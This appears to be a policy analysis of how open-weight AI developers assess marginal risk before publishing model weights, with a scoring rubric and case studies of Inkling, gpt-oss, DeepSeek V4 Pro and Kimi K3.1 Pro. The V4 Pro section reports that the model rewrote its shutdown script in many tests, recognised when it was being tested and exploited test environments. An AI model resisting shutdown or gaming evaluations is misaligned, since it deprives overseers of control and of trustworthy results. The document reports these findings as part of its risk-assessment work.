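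Google's Frontier Safety Framework leads to a similar result indirectly. It defines critical capability levels and recommends how strongly to protect the weights of models that reach them against theft. Publishing the weights would defeat that protection, so a model at one of these levels should stay closed.

| Rule | What would stop open release | Can other open models loosen it? | Weakest part |
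|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2026 | No committee approval at L2; no safety margin at L3 | Yes, by lowering the model's level | The margin has no published size |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High capability, because safeguards don't travel with the weights | Possibly, through the clause on competitors | Unpublished criteria for High |
| Meta, 2025 | Significant help with a catastrophic scenario | Partly, through "uniquely" | No figure for "significant" |
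| Amazon, 2025 | Material uplift that lets a non-expert reliably make and use a weapon | Yes, if they count as public tools | A very high bar |
| Google | A critical capability level, by implication | Not directly | The rule for open weights has to be inferred |

Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the Code's rules on capability levels cover any Mistral model advanced enough to fall under the safety chapter. Mistral chooses the levels itself, and the public may never see them.

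Some developers make the model less capable instead of stating when they would withhold it. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced steps to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release, according to 观察者网. These steps may well reduce the danger, but readers still need to know what level of remaining ability would lead the company to withhold the weights.

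Announcing a release date makes it harder for a company to act on any condition for withholding the weights. When Moonshot put Kimi K3 online in July 2026, it had already said that the weights would follow within 11 days. A company in that position can still change its mind, but users and competitors will see every day of delay as a failure. Publishing the condition with the date would make a delay easier to explain.

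### Rules that change under competition

A company can rewrite a condition it set for itself, and it is most likely to do so when the condition is about to hurt its interests. Both 刘 and 观察者网 wonder what DeepSeek will do when safety and commercial interests conflict. DeepSeek's file disappeared from its website within about a day. OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, and Anthropic replaced some of its strict commitments with ones that depend on what other companies do.

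Companies sometimes accept delays. 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safety work. Neither case involved publishing weights, and a closed developer keeps selling its existing models during a pause. These cases show only that competition doesn't rule out every delay.

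A published condition is also useful when the company breaks it. If the original version is public and dated, anyone can compare it with the revised one and ask why the threshold rose from 5% to 10% a week after the tests. The developer can make this easier by keeping every version online and promising that changes made after testing begins will apply only to the next model. Outsiders should save copies, as they did with DeepSeek's. These steps stop the company from changing the condition unnoticed, but forcing it to comply would require a law or a contract.

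Relative thresholds weaken this protection. DeepSeek can publish a model it would have withheld a year earlier without editing its policy, because competitors' releases automatically lower the model's level. Readers therefore can't detect the change by comparing versions of the policy.

### Thresholds that reveal too much

A precise condition could help an attacker. If a developer writes that it will withhold the weights when novices complete a certain step in growing a virus, it reveals which step it considers decisive. Published results could then show attackers which model helps most with that step.

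Much of a condition isn't sensitive, though. A developer can publish the required score, the number of attempts, the decision-maker and the consequence while keeping the questions and laboratory details private. "We will withhold the weights if the fine-tuned model scores more than 5 points above the best open model on our private virology test" doesn't tell anyone how to make a biological weapon. The simulated networks that testers use for cyberattacks mostly imitate those of ordinary companies, so describing them in general terms reveals little.

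If even the threshold is sensitive, the developer can deposit the full text with a government institute, in the kind of confidential register Vaccaro and colleagues propose. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the text, a short code that would change if any word of the text did. An auditor who later reads the text can use the code to confirm that the developer wrote it before the tests.

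A developer that keeps details of its assessment from the public can still share them with an outside evaluator. OpenAI kept its biology thresholds even from METR, which was reviewing the gpt-oss work under a nondisclosure agreement. DeepSeek could do better by showing its margin analysis to an outside evaluator such as Concordia AI, which has already tested one of its models. DeepSeek could then let the evaluator publish a single sentence on whether the margin was larger than the measurement error.

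## Scoring an assessment and recognising boilerplate

A rater has to score what a developer wrote about the five parts of an assessment in a way that another rater could reproduce. A scale from 0 to 3 can separate a bare assertion from a measured result without requiring very fine distinctions. The illustrative scale below combines criteria from Kapoor and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues and others, and no organisation has published it as a standard.

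| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | The document names no threats. | It lists areas of risk, such as "CBRN and cyber". | It describes the attacker, their resources and their steps for each main threat. | It also identifies the step that stops most attackers now, and gives reasons for leaving out other threats. |
| Comparison with open models | It has no such comparison. | It claims that the model adds little to open models, without naming them or giving scores. | It names the strongest open models and gives their scores on tests of the dangerous skill. | It also removes every model's safeguards, gives them all the same tools and training, and reports the gain since a fixed date. |
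| Non-AI baseline | It reports nothing about people working without AI. | It mentions existing tools, or gives experts' scores on a quiz. | It cites measured results for people who resemble the attacker and work without AI. | It also measures how much the model improves those results, or shows that an earlier trial applies. |
| Uncertainty | It has no caveats, or only general ones. | It deals with one specific source of error, without figures. | It gives the number of questions and an interval, and explains which way the tests probably err. | It also tests the claim against a margin fixed in advance, and describes a finding that would overturn it. |
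| Withholding conditions | There are none, or the developer wrote them after the tests. | The developer accepts that some findings should stop a release but does not specify any. | Before testing, the developer published a measurable finding and its consequence. | The developer also named who decides, and set a rule for revisiting the decision. |

A rater should score each threat separately, because a developer may have good evidence about one threat and none about another. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models would score 2 for biology and 0 for hacking, where OpenAI tested no other open model, and averaging the scores to 1 would hide that difference.

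### Four tests for boilerplate

Boilerplate is text so general that it would fit any model and that no test result could contradict. A rater can check each claim about risk with four questions:

- Would it still be true of another model? The rater swaps in a different model's name and reads the sentence again.
- Can a reader trace it to a result, and to the method that produced the result?
- Could any result have contradicted it?
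- Did it bear on the decision to release?

An invented example of boilerplate is "We tested the model extensively for CBRN and cyber risks and found no material increase in risk over existing open models." This sentence would fit almost any model, and it gives no result or method. It also sets no threshold for "material", so a lead of 2 points or of 10 would be compatible with it. A reader can't tell what the developer would have done if the result had been worse.

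A better version might be: "With refusals removed, the model solved 41 of 100 private virology problems, and the strongest open model solved 44. In May we promised to withhold the weights if our model led by more than 5 points." This is hardly longer and passes all four tests, which makes it worth scoring but doesn't guarantee a high score. Its weakness is that 100 problems are too few to rule out a lead of more than 5 points.

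The four tests have different consequences. A claim that no result could contradict gets no credit. A claim that readers can't trace to a result is an unsupported assertion and scores 1 at most. A claim that played no part in the decision may still be good evidence about the model, but it gets no credit towards the score for withholding conditions. If a claim would also fit another model, the rater only needs to look more closely, since two models can have similar results. Definitions and licence terms also fit many models, but the rater can ignore them because they aren't claims about risk.

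### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by Mira Murati, published the weights of its model Inkling on July 15, 2026, and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on July 30. Both models accept text, images and audio and reply in text. Each model card summarises the company's safety tests, and *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a blog post published after both releases, describes them more fully.

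The company sensibly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. It also accepted that a model can add risk even if it is less capable than the most dangerous models. It might make a harmful ability easier to use because it accepts images and audio, is easy to customise or is easier to get.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests in three areas. The first covered CBRN weapons and hacking, and examined both what the models know and whether they can use it in realistic settings. The second covered requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The company reports that both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models in every area.

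Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release:

| Tester | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in CBRN and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control: scheming, sabotage and whether the model notices that it is being tested |

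Thinking Machines says in a single sentence that the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open models or, "where relevant", did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards. Because of the "or", readers can't tell which finding applies to which area. If FAR.AI found only that Inkling's safeguards were as strong as other models', readers would learn little about the added risk from CBRN or hacking, since users can remove the safeguards.

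Thinking Machines also fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its CBRN and hacking tests. It found no new uplift, and the copies remained comparable to existing open models. This matches only the first stage of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, since Thinking Machines reports no further training on biology or hacking. The company describes the study as eliciting worst-case capabilities, but removing refusals exposes only the capabilities a model already has, and further training could add to them.

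From all this, Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling's weights would probably not make any material difference to the risk from open models.

### Applying the boilerplate tests to Inkling

Two model cards from Thinking Machines illustrate the name-swapping test. Apart from the model's name, the safety section of the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) is the same as the one in the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Inkling-Small has less than a third as many parameters as Inkling, and it scored 71.6% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a test of how well models resist harmful requests, while Inkling scored 78.0%. Yet both cards use the same words to describe the models' remaining weakness, a tendency to comply with role-play and indirect requests.

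The cards call this weakness "consistent with what you would see from any open-weight model". But in Inkling's card, the open models' scores on adversarial FORTRESS range from 36.0% to 78.0%. Readers can't learn from the identical wording how the two models differ, though the repetition doesn't mean that the company skipped any tests.

The claims about dangerous capabilities fail the tracing test because neither the post nor the cards name the tests or give scores for CBRN, hacking or loss of control. The claims do better on whether a result could have contradicted them. If Inkling had been far better at hacking than every other open model, "comparable to existing open-weight models" would have been false. But the company never defines "material", so a modest lead could also have fitted the conclusion.

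The evidence that the tests affected the decision is weak. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling*, the day after the model's release, that Thinking Machines was still testing Inkling-Small and would publish its weights "once that work is complete". The company had promised to publish when it finished the tests, without requiring that the model pass them. It might have changed its mind after a bad result, but it hadn't explained what would count as one.

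### Scoring Inkling's five parts

| Part | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1 | The post lists areas of risk, but describes no attacker, steps or obstacle for CBRN or hacking. |
| Comparison with open models | 1 | It claims that Inkling is comparable to open models, but names none and gives no figures. |
| Non-AI baseline | 0 | It uses the word "uplift" but reports nothing about people working without AI. |
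| Uncertainty | 1 | The company checked whether refusals were hiding capabilities, but gives no numbers of questions or intervals. |
| Withholding conditions | 1 | The company admits that it still has to write its stop conditions. |

The model card supplies some of what the post lacks. It names five open-weight models (Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and three closed ones, and compares them with Inkling on reasoning, coding, factual knowledge and other general abilities. Its only safety figures come from FORTRESS and another test, StrongREJECT, which measure how the released models respond to harmful requests. Thinking Machines warns that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. The comparison still scores below 2 because none of the card's figures measures a dangerous skill with safeguards removed.

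The card does make the company's conclusion more plausible. GLM-5.2 beats Inkling on 12 of the 14 general tests where the card gives both scores. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling 63.8%. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was also the strongest open model at hacking, so Inkling probably gave hackers little that they couldn't already download. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka cautions that small gaps in the card are hard to interpret, because several of the other models' scores come from outside reports and Inkling's Terminal-Bench score comes from an internal set-up. These differences in testing are less likely to explain the 19-point gap on Terminal-Bench.

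The case is less clear for audio. Across the two cards, only one other company's open-weight model, MiMo V2.5, has audio scores, and Inkling beats it on all three tests. Thinking Machines writes that it considered whether accepting images and audio could make harmful abilities easier to use, but it doesn't report what it found.

The score for withholding conditions is open to dispute. Thinking Machines lists questions it hasn't answered, including what evidence should justify opening a model further and what changes in capability should stop that process. It plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes stop conditions. This admission is more useful than a vague assurance because readers can check whether the conditions exist when the next model arrives. But the company made it after publishing both sets of weights, so a stricter rater could reasonably give a 0.

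The total is 4 out of 15, which is a grade for the published argument, not for the model. Thinking Machines could have improved the grade with little extra work. It must have had other models' results to call Inkling comparable, so naming those models and reporting their scores on each dangerous skill would have raised the score for comparison to a 2. Adding the number of questions, the intervals and a sentence on how the tests probably err would have raised the score for uncertainty to a 2 as well.

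### Adding the scores or setting a minimum

A total can hide a serious gap. Suppose two documents receive these scores:

| | Threats | Open models | Non-AI baseline | Uncertainty | Withholding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Document B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Document A has the higher total, although its developer never committed to withholding the weights after any result. If the rater requires a score of at least 1 on every part, A fails and B passes. Inkling's assessment would fail too, because it has no non-AI baseline.

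A total also gives a move from 0 to 1 the same weight as a move from 2 to 3, and it lets strength in one part offset weakness in another. Often strength in one part can't make up for that weakness, and an excellent comparison doesn't help much if the developer chose the wrong threat and so tested the wrong skill.

The safest choice is to publish all five scores and accept the document only if each one meets a set minimum. One harsh judgement can then fail an otherwise good document, so a second rater should check every score below the minimum.

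### Evidence the rater cannot see

Developers sometimes have good reason to keep results private, especially in biology. A rater can't score private results directly but can give credit when a named outside tester confirms them. The amount of credit depends on whether the tester was free to disagree in public.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard of leading AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, collects evidence on how companies handle outside testers' findings. OpenAI told the institute that testers need the company's approval to publish their findings before a release, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of testers' findings. Thinking Machines did the same for Inkling.

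A reasonable rule would give at most 1 for a private result that only the developer summarises. The part could earn a 2 if the tester publishes its own statement confirming the result. A 3 would require a tester that saw the full evidence and could publish its judgement without the developer's approval.

An Illinois law will make some of this easier. From 2028, large developers of frontier models must hire an outside auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish under the law, and post a redacted copy of the auditor's report. But the auditor will check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which is different from checking whether its claim about marginal risk is correct.

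### Short documents and polished ones

A weak model doesn't need a long assessment. Suppose a developer publishes a small model that, after fine-tuning for harm, does no better than guessing on a biology test, while an open model that runs on the same laptop scores 60%. Two sentences reporting those figures would justify leaving out a trial with human participants. The rater should then mark the non-AI baseline "not needed" rather than 0 and record the reason. Calling the model "small" isn't enough, because a small model can be very good at one dangerous task or much cheaper to run.

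A short document can also mislead a rater. Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he expected from an American AI company. That alone shouldn't lower Thinking Machines' grade, since one table of scores would have been worth more than ten extra pages of description. The company's blog post is longer and well written, but most of it isn't evidence about Inkling. Those passages discuss staged releases, research on filtering training data and plans for the future, and may still be valuable.

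To avoid rewarding polished presentation, one rater can copy each claim about risk into a plain list, with its method and result, and remove the company's name. A second rater then scores the list. A long document with few testable claims becomes a short list, and a document with good evidence isn't penalised for looking plain.

### Measuring agreement between raters

If two raters often disagree, the scores depend as much on the rater as on the document. Suppose two people score the five parts of ten documents, making 50 judgements each, and count a score of 2 or more as a pass.

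| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 18 | 7 |
| Rater A fails | 8 | 17 |

They agree on 18 + 17 = 35 of the 50 judgements, or 70%. But they would sometimes agree even if they scored at random. Rater A passes 25 parts and rater B passes 26. At those rates, chance alone would lead both to pass 25 × 26 ÷ 50 = 13 parts and both to fail 25 × 24 ÷ 50 = 12, so they would share 25 judgements. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

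*kappa = (shared judgements − judgements shared by chance) ÷ (all judgements − judgements shared by chance)*

*kappa = (35 − 25) ÷ (50 − 25) = 0.4*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The raters' kappa here is 0.4, which is too low to support ranking developers whose totals differ by a point or two.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly every document is poor. If each rater fails 45 of the 50 parts, they would be expected to agree on 41 by chance alone, so they could report 82% agreement with a kappa of zero.

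After calculating kappa, the raters should look at where they disagreed. If 9 of the 15 disagreements are in the uncertainty row, its wording is probably unclear. They can rewrite it and try again on documents neither has scored. For the full scale from 0 to 3, weighted kappa treats a 1 against a 2 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 3.

High agreement between two raters doesn't prove that their scores are right. If both are impressed by long documents, they will agree with each other and make the same mistake.

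### What existing scorecards reward

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on what they disclose. The centre's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* shows the scoring for one company. Each item is scored 0 or 1 and has a question, a rule for awarding the point and an example answer.

Developers get points for disclosure, whatever it reveals. One item covers the pay, location and workplace protections of the people who create training data, and a developer gets the point even for disclosing that it doesn't know. But a partial answer can score 0. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained on web pages, e-books and licensed data, but it got a 0 for its methods of acquiring data, partly because it hadn't made clear whether it collected the e-books itself or took them from an existing dataset.

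Under a similar item for marginal-risk assessments, a developer might earn a point for stating whether it compared its model with other open models. A developer that answered "we did not" would earn that point but score 0 for the comparison on the scale above. The advantage of the Stanford method is that two raters can easily agree on a yes-or-no question that comes with a model answer.

The 2025 results also show that publishing weights doesn't make a company transparent in other ways. The average score was 41 out of 100, and IBM scored highest with 95. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models.

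The Future of Life Institute also tries to grade quality. For its summer 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. The area closest to marginal-risk assessment has six items: tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Only the item on uplift trials mentions marginal risk. It covers the non-AI baseline because it involves experiments that compare people with and without AI, using models without safety filters. None of the companies had run such a trial on the flagship model under review. No item in this area includes a comparison with existing open-weight models.

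The institute's grades also mix the quality of an assessment with the danger of the model. An A requires thorough, reproducible and independently reviewed tests and "no serious harm potential". Read literally, this rule means that a company that carefully measured a serious risk and reported it honestly couldn't get an A. The scale from 0 to 3 avoids this problem by grading only the argument.

Each panel member decides how much weight to give each item. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the panel agreed. An A and an F average to a C, just as two Cs do. The institute concedes that it relies mainly on public documents and can't easily distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little.

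A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated how leading companies work to prevent catastrophic risks. The site was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, which still uses the site's list of the companies' safety research. The scorecard therefore doesn't cover Inkling or the other 2026 releases.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral, which finished last in the summer index, objected that the institute's approach penalises open-source work. The company argued that businesses can build the safety controls they need into open-weight models, and that outsiders can examine such models independently. The objection has some basis, because one item measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, and a developer that publishes its weights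 can hardly do well on it. But companies score better on another item if their weights are downloadable, because this lets users keep their data private.

The objection doesn't explain Mistral's F for risk assessment. DeepSeek and Z.AI, which also publish their best models' weights, received the same grade. The institute's evidence sheets show almost no published tests of dangerous capabilities from any of the three. Z.AI had reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but the institute didn't count this as risk assessment because Z.AI presented it only as a benchmark result. An open-weight developer could explain what such a score means for attackers and compare it with earlier open models' scores without keeping any weights private.

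## What published releases contain

Most open-weight releases lack the evidence a rater would need to give them a good score. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. (A family is a group of related models, such as gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.) Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed criteria, and most met none.

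### Two surveys of the documents

RAND published the review on May 4, 2026. Paskov and colleagues argue that developers' testing practices, which mostly suit closed models, miss the risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" instead, and the four criteria describe what it requires. If most of the 37 families met none of the criteria, at least 19 failed all four and at most 17 met some but not all.

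RAND's summary gives these totals without defining the criteria or naming the family that passed. The most likely candidate is gpt-oss, because another survey singled it out for its tests of modified copies, and Stephen Casper co-wrote both surveys.

The totals show how rarely developers adapt their tests to open weights, but not how rarely they assess marginal risk. A developer could retrain its model for harm and test the result thoroughly without testing another company's model.

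The other survey is part of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which appeared in a journal in March 2026 but covers models available in October 2025. The researchers selected the ten organisations with the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, among those that had released a general-purpose model in 2025. They recorded how much information the documents for each organisation's most popular 2025 model contained on five kinds of safeguard. The table shows two of them.

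| Models | Choosing training data for safety | Testing copies that someone has modified |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite-3.3 (IBM) | A section | No mention |
| Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia), Phi-4 (Microsoft) | A paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba) | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 (Z.AI), EXAONE-Deep (LG), Llada-8B | No mention | No mention |

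The ten developers wrote nothing about the other three: training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing where copies end up.

Only the right-hand column directly concerns marginal risk, because it covers what an attacker could do with the weights. Careful selection of training data may make a model safer, but a description of that selection doesn't show what dangerous abilities remain. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had also released separate models that screen for harmful content. An attacker will leave these out, though a bank can run one alongside the main model.

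The researchers also examined six image and video generators, chosen mainly because people often use them to make deepfakes. The documents for FLUX and Wan2.x had a few sentences on choosing training data for safety. Otherwise, the documents for the six models contained nothing on any of the five safeguards. These models had the thinnest documentation, even though sexual imagery is the misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues had found the clearest marginal risk.

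The survey's researchers acknowledge its limits. They measured how much developers wrote, not how good it was, and "no mention" doesn't mean that a developer did nothing. Choosing models by downloads also favours small models, which many people can run, over large ones, which may be more dangerous.

To the researchers' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Thinking Machines has since reported more limited tests of this kind for Inkling, so developers have now reported them for at least two models. In July 2025, a month before gpt-oss came out, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that there was no public evidence that leading open-weight developers rigorously evaluated safety.

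### An outside assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released the August version of its V4 Pro model on August 13, 2026, and that Concordia AI published an assessment of it 104 days later, on November 25. The assessment came too late to help people decide in August whether to download or host the model, or to persuade DeepSeek to keep the weights private.

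DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). According to the report, Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, the two sides fixed the fee in advance regardless of the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings. These are better terms than METR had with OpenAI, which could approve what METR published about gpt-oss.

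The tests covered hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the August model with DeepSeek's April version, two open-weight models (Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. It found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed and best open-weight models in all five areas.

A marginal-risk assessment needs this kind of comparison, which tests dangerous skills against named open models. But the reference set may be slightly too recent. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates Kimi K3 to July and GLM-5.3 to August. If people could not yet download GLM-5.3 on August 13, the fair comparison for that day would be with Kimi K3 and older models. Concordia AI's overall finding could then be correct even if V4 Pro led the available open models in some area.

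According to the findings, V4 Pro can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beats human scores on some tests and may help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. In chemistry, it has extensive knowledge but was not the strongest of the models tested.

The results with and without guardrails concern how well DeepSeek can limit misuse of its own service. V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia AI used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and adapted them to the model's responses. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

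The guarded results are irrelevant to the risk from publishing the weights. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the US research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas. These weak safeguards may not add much marginal risk, since an attacker can also remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. What V4 Pro can do without its safeguards matters more for marginal risk.

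Concordia AI partly answered that question. It checked the logs for refusals that could be mistaken for a lack of ability and looked for signs that the models had seen the test questions before. But its conclusions rest on black-box testing, in which testers send requests to a model through an API without changing the model. Anyone could have downloaded V4 Pro and fine-tuned it for hacking or biology, and black-box tests can't show how capable the resulting model would be.

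The most widely reported figure, that V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant unguarded tests, also needs careful interpretation, because Concordia AI saw frequent signs that the model recognised the shutdown tests as tests. V4 Pro also sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Concordia AI found few exact shortcuts of this kind, but they could make a model look more capable than it is.

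Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities don't necessarily mean lower risk in use. This is true of a service with millions of users, where poor safeguards matter a great deal. For a skilled attacker choosing among downloadable models, capabilities matter more than safeguards.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot instead tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in late October 2026, worse at hacking before publishing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that autonomous AI could make cyberattacks much worse.

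Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports three scores on a hacking test:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, with that material removed from training | 81% |

Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, and the model failed twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. But compared with Kimi K3, which people could already download, the released model gained 48 points. "We cut its hacking skills" is true of the version that Moonshot kept private, while the version it published is far better at hacking than its predecessor. (The increase over the best open model may be smaller than 48 points, because GLM-5.3 came out between the two.)

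The reduction may not last, either. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the model shares a base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot removed the material only from that later stage, and the base still contains whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. Someone with similar material could restore the lost ability by fine-tuning the model. The 90.5% score is therefore a better guide than 81% to what a well-equipped attacker could get from the weights.

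Filtering works better when it happens earlier in training. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, which found that removing harmful training data could be more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. That result doesn't transfer easily to K3.1 Pro if Moonshot filtered only the later training. Hacking is also hard to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

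Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the higher score. If it had reported only the 81%, outsiders would not have known how little the removal achieved or what retraining might restore. The account appears in a post that otherwise consists mostly of benchmark gains, and Maier calls it frank and unusual for a model launch. Maier also notes that outsiders couldn't check the figures at launch, because Moonshot had only promised the weights by November 4. Moonshot met that date.

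To give a high score, a rater would want results from the same test on GLM-5.3 and the other leading open models, with safeguards removed from all of them. The rater would also want to know the test result at which Moonshot would have kept the weights private, because the 81% and 90.5% figures alone don't explain how a developer choosing between them decides what is low enough.

### The five parts in three assessments

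The evidence on gpt-oss, Inkling and V4 Pro is detailed enough to compare part by part. The gpt-oss column combines OpenAI's model card with its fine-tuning study, and the V4 Pro column describes Concordia AI's assessment.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | A skilled attacker with at least $1 million for computing, in biology and hacking | Areas of risk, without attackers or steps | Five areas of risk, with the limits of the model's help in hacking |
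| Comparison with open models | Three named models in biology, none in hacking | A claim of similarity, without names or scores on dangerous skills | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 |
| Non-AI baseline | Experts' test scores | None | Human scores on some biology tests |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, steps not taken and the likely direction of one error | A check for abilities hidden by refusals, without figures | Checks for leaked questions, refusals and awareness of being tested |
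| Withholding conditions | The "High" threshold, with exact criteria kept private | Promised for a later framework | DeepSeek posted its conditions in December, after this release |
| When readers got the evidence | With the weights | A summary with the weights, more in a later post | 104 days after the weights |

With each of the five criteria scored from 0 to 3, the gpt-oss documents would score about 8 out of 15 for biology, against 4 for Inkling. They would get 2 each for threats, comparison and uncertainty, and 1 each for the non-AI baseline and withholding conditions. A more generous rater might give 2 for withholding conditions, even though the criteria for High are unpublished, because OpenAI's framework already set out the consequence of reaching High when the tests were run, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results against that framework.

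The total for hacking would be lower because OpenAI tested no other open model. So even the most thorough of these documents earns only about half the available points in its higher-scoring subject.

Concordia AI's assessment is harder to place on the scale. It supplies evidence that DeepSeek could use in a marginal-risk argument, but an outside evaluator can't supply the developer's reasons for publishing. DeepSeek's December policy requires its next model card to include outside results, so it would need them before the release, not 15 weeks afterwards.

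The non-AI baseline is the weakest row. None of the three assessments measured what people resembling the attacker could do without AI.

### Why so much is missing

Some small models are too weak to need a full assessment, but that doesn't explain the pattern in the October 2025 survey. The report on DeepSeek-R1, which was among the most capable open-weight models of early 2025, covered none of the five safeguards, while the reports on the much smaller Granite-3.3 and Phi-4 both covered the choice of training data.

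It explains even less about the leading models of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web.

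Mistral Large 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also seem to be strong models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares models on work that security teams do, such as writing rules that detect cyberattacks. On every measure, the best open model scored within 0.04 of the best closed one, on a scale where the top score was 1.00. Qwen3.8 led one stage with 0.79, against 0.76 for the best closed model. On another stage, Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 all scored 1.00.

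The typical closed model was ahead of the typical open one on most measures, and the researchers caution against ranking models by the small gaps between those at the top. Detecting attacks is also a different skill from carrying them out, so these scores don't show that Mistral Large 4 or Qwen3.8 is dangerous. But models this capable need to be tested before anyone can call them too weak to matter.

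Ergo shows how a short assessment could work and how it could go wrong. Amazon published Ergo's weights about four weeks after Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro, the stronger model overall. If K3.1 Pro also beats Ergo on each dangerous skill, and attackers can run it at a similar cost, a few scores would be enough to show that Ergo adds little risk. But Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro at hacking, so Ergo could be better at hacking despite being weaker overall.

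Cost explains why developers rarely run laboratory trials, but it explains other gaps less well. Comparing a model with two or three others on existing tests is much cheaper, and developers already do this for coding and mathematics. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alibaba could all have afforded to test copies of their models fine-tuned for harm, but no such test appears in the documents in the October 2025 survey.

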